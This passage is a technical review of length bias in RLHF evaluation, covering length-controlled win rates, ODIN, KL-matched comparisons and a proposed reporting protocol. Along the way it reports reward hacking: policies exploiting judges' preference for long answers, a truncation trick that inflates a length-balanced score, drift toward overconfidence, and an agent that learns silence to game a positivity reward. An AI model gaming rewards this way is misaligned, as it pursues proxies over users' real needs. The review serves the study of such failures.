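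The remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality rather than a failure of the correction. A model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and a good judge should score its answer lower. GPT-4 Turbo's results are consistent with this, since its corrected win rate fell by 8 points with the concise prompt and rose by less than 2 with the verbose one.

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). This is encouraging, but Arena users favour longer answers, so agreement with their rankings doesn't prove that the metric is free of length bias. The models also come from many developers and differ far more from one another than the checkpoints in a typical matched-KL comparison do.

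On the March 2024 leaderboard, the length correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2%, the largest gain among the top models. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline. Open models trained with RLHF or similar methods lost the most. One that combined DPO with best-of-16 averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

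### Comparing answers of similar length

A simpler approach is to compare answers only within groups of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did with their 20-token bands. Dubois and colleagues tested a coarse version, the length-balanced win rate. It averages the win rate on prompts where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter.

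The length-balanced win rate needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it needs enough answers in each group. For example, suppose a policy writes the longer answer on 720 of 800 prompts and wins 60% of those, but wins only 30% of the other 80. Its raw win rate is 57%, while weighting the two groups equally gives a length-balanced win rate of 45%. Because the 80 prompts get half the weight, the standard error rises from about 1.8 points to 2.7.

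Small groups also make the metric easy to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting system had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but its length-balanced win rate was 40.8 points higher, probably because a few intact answers won nearly every comparison in the "longer" group, which counts for half of the score.

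The regression is vulnerable to the same attack, because it can attribute the truncated answers' losses to their length. It gave these answers a win rate of 25.9% when nothing was done to prevent this. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalize large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the model term explains as much of the result as possible. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

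In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare policies that actually write answers of similar average length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model with PPO and with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, ReMax, using many combinations of settings. They plotted GPT-4's judgement of each checkpoint against its mean response length, so the frontier has length on its horizontal axis instead of KL.

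The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins against the starting model minus the percentage of losses, measured on 300 prompts. A score of 60 corresponds to an ordinary win rate of 55% if ties count as half a win.

ODIN is a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to predict human preferences. Training makes one output correlate with length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it. Chen and colleagues discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. The remaining output had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted 69.2% of preferences correctly, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

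Policies trained with ODIN had a higher frontier than those trained with the ordinary reward model at every mean length from 210 tokens upwards (the starting model averaged 220), although the search over settings for the ordinary reward model was larger and included length penalties and limits on the reward. Eight students also compared answers from policies with matching mean lengths of roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at each length, by a margin that grew as answers got longer.

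Small differences between frontiers are less reliable. If 40% of comparisons are ties, a score from 300 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, and tighter clipping in PPO raised the frontier by only about 2.5 points. A frontier is also made up of the best of many noisy scores, so it tends to rise as researchers try more settings. This effect should have favoured the ordinary reward model here, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing.

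Policies with the same mean length can still differ in length on individual prompts. One policy might write 240 tokens for every prompt, while another writes 80 for simple questions and 400 for difficult ones. If the second scores higher, the reason may be that it chooses length better, which is a real improvement but still an effect of length.

### Limits of the regression

The regression adjusts for length based only on the difference in length between two answers, so a 150-token answer compared with a 50-token baseline gets the same adjustment as a 1,150-token answer compared with a 1,050-token baseline. But Zhao and colleagues found that reward models' preference for longer answers flattens above about 100 tokens and sometimes reverses. If judges behave similarly, the regression adjusts too little for short answers and too much for long ones. The hyperbolic tangent also can't represent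 a reversal.

Length is also hard to separate from the model when the tested model almost always writes more than the baseline. Suppose its answers are 100 tokens longer on average, with a standard deviation of 25 tokens. The hyperbolic tangent is then above 0.96 on about 98% of prompts, so the length term is nearly constant, like the model term. Because of the penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$, the fit should assign most of the length effect to the model term. The correction could therefore be much too small for a policy that adds a similar amount of text to every answer. More generally, the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation if the two models rarely write answers of equal length.

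Comparing long and short answers across different prompts is also a poor substitute for comparing them on the same prompt. A model may write more on prompts that it happens to answer well, and the regression can then wrongly attribute the higher quality to length. The prompt term removes only the part of this pattern that tracks how difficult each prompt is for the baseline.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests Huang and colleagues' length correction for reward models, which fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length across many prompts and subtracts the curve from the reward. Five reward models each chose among 64 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over all answers, but slightly increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. Four of the five reward models ended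 up favouring shorter answers. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction did not remove the length effect that influences selection.

The regression can remove real improvements too. In the earlier example, the tuned model won 70% of comparisons when its answers were 100 tokens longer. A corrected win rate of 50% is right if the extra tokens were padding that the judge liked. But the data would look the same if they were a worked example that users needed, and the correction would then remove a real gain. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the simplifying assumption that users want models compared as if their answers had equal length.

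Length can affect even the corrected score. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a result from Yuan and colleagues' *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers. The standard error of a win rate near 26% on 805 prompts is at most 1.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole range. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, but a difference of a few points between methods with different answer lengths could still come from length. *Reward Bias Substitution* applies this caution to its own results, where two corrected reward models chose answers with length-controlled win rates 1 to 2 points below parity.

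*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also introduces a benchmark that controls length through the prompt. It adds a target length to 802 of the AlpacaEval instructions. Each target is the length of the shortest answer that three strong models gave to that instruction. The baseline answers come from the same three models and meet the targets. The benchmark tests answers that the model actually writes, which reduces the need to extrapolate. But a model may answer differently when it has a length target, so a matching KL would have to be measured on the same modified prompts.

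### When correcting for length moves the problem elsewhere

Removing length from a reward can lead training to exploit other features that the reward model still favours. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this shift from one bias to another.

The main experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each value. The table gives the averages. AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

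| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and testing only multiple-choice questions would have revealed no harm. On open-ended questions, however, the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. The paper attributes this to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes words, and to reward models tending to score confident answers higher.

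The loss of accuracy is better supported than the explanation that the policy came to rely more on the reward model's preference for confidence, which the paper does not test directly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty, and all runs used the same policy and reward model.

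A simple model from the paper's proofs shows why the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of length, confident tone and true quality, which are jointly normal among the reference model's answers. The policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes average quality by

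$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\,\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the covariance between quality and length is 0.5, meaning longer answers tend to be better, quality falls by 0.5. With a covariance of −0.5, it rises by 0.5. Average confidence changes according to its own covariance with length.

These covariances describe the reference model's answers and may differ in the fixed dataset developers use to test a reward model. The paper proves that no score calculated only from such a dataset can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the score uses the true reward, so the test must include the trained policy's answers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval includes them, but it doesn't measure whether the policy has become more confident or more flattering. According to the paper, none of 30 published works on correcting reward biases measured enough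 other features of the policy's answers to rule out substitution.

If the judge also favours lists or a confident tone, methods that produce them still get a higher length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features, which would help with biases researchers already know about.

### A corrected win rate against an uncorrected KL

Even if a length-controlled win rate worked perfectly, plotting it against sequence-level KL would treat length inconsistently. The win rate describes hypothetical answers as long as the baseline's, while the KL describes the answers the policy actually writes.

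The table shows this for three invented policies. The reference model and the first policy always write 200 tokens. The second policy diverges from the reference model at the same rate per token as the first but writes 300 tokens. The third writes the same answers as the first, then adds 100 tokens to which it and the reference model assign the same probabilities. The extra text raises the judge's score only because it makes the answer longer. The table omits the KL from the decision to keep writing.

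| | 200 tokens | 300 tokens, steady drift | 300 tokens, predictable ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sequence-level KL (nats) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| KL over the first 200 tokens (nats) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second policy's longer answers raise both its raw win rate and its KL. Correcting the win rate for length removes the gain in win rate but not the added KL, so the second policy looks less efficient than the first even though it changes its wording by the same amount per token. Dividing KL by length fixes this, but the padding then makes the third policy look more efficient than the first.

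The correction instead favors a method that writes shorter answers than the baseline. It raises the method's win rate to what the method might have achieved with longer answers, but the method's KL doesn't include the divergence that the extra tokens would have added.

To treat length consistently, the KL and the win rate must refer to answers of the same length. In this example, that means using the KL over the first 200 tokens, which is equal for all three policies. When the reference model's answers vary in length, the corresponding measure is the sum in the section on reward models, which weights each position's next-token KL by the share of the reference model's answers that reach it. The win rate must then also use the reference model as its baseline. AlpacaEval's usual baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, so its correction adjusts answers to GPT-4 Turbo's length. Zhao and colleagues instead used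 their starting model's answers as the baseline.

ODIN's frontier compares policies at the lengths they actually write, so it doesn't rely on hypothetical answers. But it doesn't show KL, so one method could lead at a given length simply because it moved further from the reference model. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off when they varied $\beta$, since a stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long but also lowered the win score.

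## What a matched-KL comparison can show when methods change length differently

Correcting KL for length can change which method wins. The table shows this for two hypothetical methods that start from the same reference model. Win rates are against that model.

| | KL (nats) | Mean length (tokens) | KL per token (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 150 | 0.067 | 60% |
| Method B, early checkpoint | 10 | 250 | 0.040 | 58% |
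| Method B, late checkpoint | 20 | 300 | 0.067 | 64% |

Method A leads by 2 points when the methods are matched at 10 nats of total KL, but B leads by 4 when they are matched at 0.067 nats per token. The results conflict because matching KL per token gives the method with longer answers a larger total budget. Late in training, B's answers are twice as long as A's, so B can use twice as many nats.

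More runs would not necessarily resolve the conflict. Suppose A at 20 nats writes 160 tokens and wins 66% of comparisons. A then leads at both 10 and 20 nats, while B still leads at 0.067 nats per token. Choosing between total KL and KL per token requires deciding what KL is supposed to measure.

### How sequence-level KL limits rare outputs

Sequence-level KL limits how probable training can make any kind of output, and per-token KL does not. Take any set of responses, such as all those that reveal a password. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model produces one of them, and $p$ the probability that the policy does. If we record only whether the response is in the set, we discard information, and discarding information can't increase KL. For a policy with a KL of $K$ nats, therefore,

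$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; K.$$

The table gives the largest $p$ that satisfies this inequality.

| Probability under the reference model | 1 nat | 2 nats | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 39% | 80% | no limit |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 11% | 27% | 52% |

At 5 nats, a one-in-a-million output can reach a probability of about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1/q)$, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million output, even $p = 1$ satisfies the inequality, so the bound no longer limits $p$. Below that point, a policy can reach the bound exactly by producing the output with probability $p$ and otherwise answering as the reference model would.

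Response length does not appear in the inequality, so a limit on total KL limits an output's probability at any length. A limit on KL per token does not, because the total depends on length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response has 5 nats and the 41% limit applies, but a 300-token response has 15 nats and the inequality gives no limit. Likewise, for the invented methods, A's 10 nats keep the probability of a one-in-a-million output below 76%, while the inequality gives no limit for B's late checkpoint, which has the same KL per token.

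The bound also holds for averages over prompts, with the average KL on the right and the average probabilities on the left, but this version does not constrain each prompt separately. A policy with an average KL of 5 nats could have 500 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, and it could do almost anything on that 1%.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how a policy can use its total KL budget early in a conversation and benefit for the rest of it. They trained an agent to play a teacher chatting with a student, played by the base version of the language model Mixtral. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and each chat ended after 256 tokens. The agent's design limited its total KL from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per chat.

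With 20 nats of KL, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. Much of the agent's KL came from the first few silences. After those, the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL.

When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chats without changing the total KL budget, KL per token fell, but empty replies became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat one. For this reason, they advise developers to think in terms of total KL. A reader who saw only the average of 0.08 nats per token in the 256-token chats might expect slightly altered wording throughout, rather than empty replies from the teacher.

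### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is relative to the reference model, which may give bad outputs a higher probability than the people it imitates would. Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Their agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the human data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model.

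They also prove a theorem about an idealized predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data. Once something simple happens for the first time, a policy can pursue nearly the highest possible reward from then on at a limited total KL. The limit depends on how simple the event and the goal are, not on how long the policy runs. Real language models only loosely resemble this predictor, but the silent teacher shows the same pattern, in which starting the behavior adds most of the KL and repeating it adds little.

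A KL limit also restricts how far a policy can raise an output's probability, but not how much a rare output can add to the average reward. Suppose an output with probability $q$ under the reference model has reward $(\ln 1/q)^2$. With KL limited to 1 nat, a policy can raise a one-in-a-thousand output, with a reward of 48, to 22%, which adds about 10 to the average reward. It can raise a one-in-a-billion output, with a reward of 429, to 5.9%, which adds about 25. Still rarer outputs add more, with no upper bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that a KL constraint can fail to control the proxy reward in this way when extreme scores are common enough. It proposes constraining Rényi divergence instead, a family of measures that give large probability ratios more weight than KL does.

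### The best possible result at each KL

Another advantage of sequence-level KL is that we know in theory how well any method could do at a given value. For example, Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n is nearly optimal. A policy's win rate against the reference model is the average rank $u$ of its answers, where an answer's rank is the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. Among all policies with the same KL, the average is highest when $u$ has a density proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the KL. Under best-of-n, $u$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is very similar.

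The win rates of best-of-$n$ and the best possible policy with the same KL differ most at $n = 2$. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and wins 66.7% of comparisons, while the best possible policy wins 67.6%. The calculation does not involve length, but it assumes that no single answer is very probable and that the judge uses the same reward that selected the answers.

By the same formula, a 60.7% win rate requires only about 0.07 nats in theory, but the best DPO run of Ahrabian and colleagues had that win rate at 55 nats. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the policy learned from one set of preferences and a separate reward model scored it. The gap still suggests that most of the policy's KL came from changes that did not help it win. If so, a comparison at equal KL mostly shows which method has less of this unhelpful KL, and drift repeated over a longer answer is one obvious source of it.

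*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers reward instead of win rate and proves that best-of-n with $n = e^K$ matches the optimal policy as responses become long. It uses a very simple model in which all responses have the same length, the reference model draws each token independently, and the reward is a sum over tokens. Because $n = e^K$, the number of samples needed at a fixed KL per token grows exponentially with length, as in the earlier comparison of best-of-n with trained policies.

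Monteiro Paes and colleagues make no such assumptions when they estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL. Because the optimal policy for a penalty $\beta$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, one can draw $n$ answers to a prompt from the reference model and give answer $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

The optimal policy's average reward is then approximately $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and its KL is approximately $\sum_i w_i \ln(n w_i)$. Repeating this calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces the whole frontier without training a model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 answers per prompt and found that 1,000 were usually enough. Small values of $\beta$ require more answers, because a few high-scoring ones have nearly all the weight.

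This estimate of the KL can't exceed $\ln n$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 answers. The method therefore can't measure how far a policy at 20 or 50 nats is below the best possible reward at that KL. The reward is the reward model's score, so if that model scores longer answers higher, the frontier includes any reward that can be gained through length.

The same weights could show how much of a method's added length is needed to maximize reward at a given KL. Their theorem gives the optimal policy's average of any second score, which can be length. If answer $i$ has weight $w_i$ and length $T_i$, the optimal policy's mean length is approximately $\sum_i w_i T_i$. Suppose this gives 180 tokens at 5 nats, while a PPO policy with the same KL averages 300. The extra 120 tokens are then unnecessary for reaching the highest reward at that KL, even if the reward model favors long answers.

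### Different behaviour at the same KL

Near the frontier, KL and reward together limit how much a policy can differ from the optimal one. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy has no more KL than the optimal policy and its reward is at most $\varepsilon$ lower, its KL from the optimal policy is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward shortfall of 0.01, that is 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs, such as answers above a given length, then differs by at most about 22 percentage points between the two policies. Two methods this close to the frontier at the same KL therefore can't have very different length distributions.

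The result guarantees almost nothing far below the frontier. With the same $\beta$ and a shortfall of 1 point, two policies could each be 10 nats from the optimal one, in different directions. Trained policies are often far below the frontier. The experiments of Gui and colleagues, in which answer length nearly doubled without a matching change in estimated KL, may be an example. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern when they warn against comparing algorithms by KL.

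Two policies with equal KL can have very different limits on how likely a rare output can become. Best-of-5, with a KL of at most 0.81 nats, can't make any output more than five times as likely as it is under the reference model, so a one-in-a-million output stays below five in a million. The KL bound alone would allow another policy with 0.81 nats to produce that output 7.9% of the time. The two policies count as equally far from the reference in a matched-KL comparison, although the maximum probability of the rare output is more than 10,000 times higher for one than for the other. Reporting the largest log-ratios in the sample alongside the average would give some warning, but a sample can easily miss the rare outputs that matter most.

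### Long reasoning traces

Models trained to reason often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a tiny KL divergence per token can add up to a total too large to limit rare outputs. For a one-in-a-million output, the limit disappears at 13.8 nats. A 10,000-token trace passes that total at an average of only 0.0014 nats per token, a rate that any useful amount of training will probably exceed.

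KL per token is no more informative here, because averaging over thousands of unchanged tokens hides a few important changes. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between the trained and base models during generation to test whether the few positions with high divergence mattered. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers reduced performance to the base model's level.

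For example, if 2% of the positions in a 10,000-token trace change by 0.1 nats each, the total KL is 20 nats and the average is 0.002 nats per token. The total is too high to limit how likely a one-in-a-million output can become, and the average is so low that a large change in ability looks negligible.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model. In an example response to a reasoning question, reinforcement learning changed the rank of 15 tokens in the base model's ordering, while supervised fine-tuning changed 390. KL was also much lower after reinforcement learning. These counts are totals, like sequence-level KL, so comparing how much the two methods changed per token also requires the response lengths.

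One could measure KL on the final answer instead of the whole trace. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and the trained model 70%. The KL between these two right-or-wrong distributions is 0.18 nats, even if the KL over whole traces is 50 nats. The answer-level KL measures how far the results have moved and doesn't grow just because the trace gets longer. But it ignores the reasoning, so it can't support a guarantee about what a model writes or does before it answers.

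### Length as a confounder or as part of the method

Researchers often call length a confounder in two different situations, which need different corrections. In the strict sense, a confounder is an outside factor that affects the result and happens to differ between the groups being compared. Suppose one team runs method A with a limit of 256 tokens, and another runs method B with a limit of 1,024. B's answers may be longer and better only because of the higher limit. Rerunning both methods with the same limit, starting model, prompts and sampling settings removes this problem. A statistical correction for length is a poor substitute because it also removes any lengthening that B itself causes.

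If the settings are equal and B still writes more, the extra length is an effect of B. Length is then a mediator, a variable through which the method partly affects the score. Whether to adjust for it depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for users needs the total effect, including any benefit of fuller answers, and should compare the answers as written. Testing whether B improves the content of answers apart from making them longer requires a comparison at equal length.

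Suppose we train method B's late checkpoint, which has a 64% win rate, again with a length penalty. It now writes 150-token answers at the same KL divergence of 20 nats and wins 61% of the time. Its lead over 50% has fallen from 14 points to 11, so 3 of the original 14 points depended on longer answers.

Those 3 points could come from useful detail or from the judge's bias toward long answers, and a length-controlled win rate would remove both effects. If the cause is bias, the right correction is a better judge. A rewriting test like that of Kim and colleagues can help identify the cause. If the win rate falls when a rewrite removes only filler, the judge was rewarding length.

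Selecting answers of equal length after training can introduce a new error. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. Method A writes 150 tokens for every prompt and gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Method B also writes 150 tokens for easy prompts and gets 80% right, but it writes 300 tokens for hard prompts and gets 60% right. Overall, B leads by 70% to 60%. Among 150-token answers, B leads by 80% to 60% because all of its short answers are to easy prompts, but the methods are equally accurate on the prompts where both write 150 tokens. Length matching therefore has to be done within each prompt, and a control run that changes the length of answers to all prompts is better still.

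### Which measure answers which question

These considerations suggest a different pair of measurements for each purpose.

| Question | Measure of change | Measure of result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely could a rare, harmful output become? | Sequence-level KL on each prompt, not divided by length | The largest probability the bound allows | No limit above $\ln(1/q)$ |
| How much does training change a typical token? | Total KL divided by total tokens, with a plot by position | None needed | Predictable text lowers the average |
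| How strongly has the method optimized the proxy? | Proxy reward | Gold reward | The proxy may reward length |
| Which method writes better answers at equal length? | KL of policies that write equally long answers | Win rate of those answers | Requires extra training runs |
| Which model should users get? | Sequence-level KL, as a sign of possible side effects | Quality of the answers as written, and their cost | Depends on an unbiased judge |

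Sequence-level KL is the right choice for a guarantee about rare outputs, even if a method produces longer answers, because the model can depart from the reference model at each additional token. KL per token is the natural measure of how much the model has changed at a typical token, although predictable text dilutes it. The plot of KL by position shows whether a low average comes from small changes everywhere or from a few large ones.

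Gao and colleagues suggest measuring optimization pressure by the proxy reward itself, since training directly increases it. This works only when both methods use the same reward model, because scores from different reward models have different scales.

In the opening example, A is the better choice under a strict limit of 10 nats. B's late checkpoint gives better answers for the same change per token, if the judge is right to prefer them. Neither result shows which method would produce better answers at equal length, because the three runs all produced answers of different lengths.

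### A reporting protocol

A paper that compares methods by KL could let readers check the effect of length by reporting five things for every point on its plot:

1. **Both KLs.** Give sequence-level KL and total KL divided by total tokens. State the estimator, the sampling settings, and whether the total includes the end-of-sequence token.
2. **Length distributions.** Show how long the answers of the policy and the reference model are, as well as the means. Include the share of answers that reach the token limit.
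3. **The length term of KL.** Estimate the KL between the two models' length distributions on each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. **Intervals.** Give the uncertainty of both KL and win rate, and include the variation between training runs with different random seeds.
5. **A length-matched control run.** Train at least one method again so that its answers are as long as the other's, at a similar KL.

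The length term, separated earlier from the KL of content at equal length, is the hardest of these to estimate because it requires many answers to the same prompt. With 100 answers from each model sorted by length into 10 bins, random error alone produces an estimate of about 0.09 nats when the true value is zero. That is as large as the smallest KL needed to raise the mean length of geometrically distributed answers by half. With 1,000 answers from each model, the error falls to about 0.009 nats. Pooling lengths from different prompts would require fewer samples, but the estimate could be much too low because variation between prompts hides changes within them.

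Means and standard deviations are enough to estimate the minimum KL that a change in length requires. If the reference model's lengths on a prompt are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, raising the mean by $\Delta$ tokens takes at least $\Delta^2/2s^2$ nats. Suppose the reference model in the opening example averages 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 60 on each prompt. The change in length then accounts for at least 1.4 of the 10 nats at B's early checkpoint and at least 3.1 of the 20 at its late checkpoint. The minimum for A is zero. The remaining nats include drift in the wording of the extra tokens, so these figures don't measure everything that length adds to B's KL.

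Confidence intervals matter because differences between methods are often small. On a test of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, A's 2-point lead over B at 10 nats and B's 4-point lead at equal KL per token each have a standard error of about 2.4 points if the errors are independent. The reversal could therefore be due to chance. Detecting a 2-point difference with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 prompts, or fewer if the two methods tend to win on the same prompts.

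The control run works best when it changes length in both directions. Making B write less may harm it in other ways, as when a length penalty lowered trivia accuracy in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and making A write more may only add padding. If A still leads at 10 nats both when the two methods write 150 tokens and when they write 250, length can't explain its lead. If A leads only at 150 tokens, we can conclude only that A is better at short answers.

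Papers routinely plot reward or win rate against sequence-level KL, and many include best-of-n as a baseline. Reporting mean length is common but far from universal. Gui and colleagues plotted win rate against both KL and mean length, a good precedent for showing the two side by side. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave 95% intervals for their estimates of the best attainable reward and its KL.

Length-matched runs have precedents too. Park and colleagues compared DPO policies with equal mean lengths, and in the ODIN study people compared answers from policies matched in the same way. Neither study also held KL fixed. Making such runs a standard part of matched-KL comparisons, reporting the length term of KL, and calculating the optimal policy's length from reference samples are all proposals. The first four items mostly need more samples from existing models. The control run needs new training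 and may take several attempts to match both length and KL, so researchers will probably reserve it for comparisons where the methods' response lengths clearly differ.
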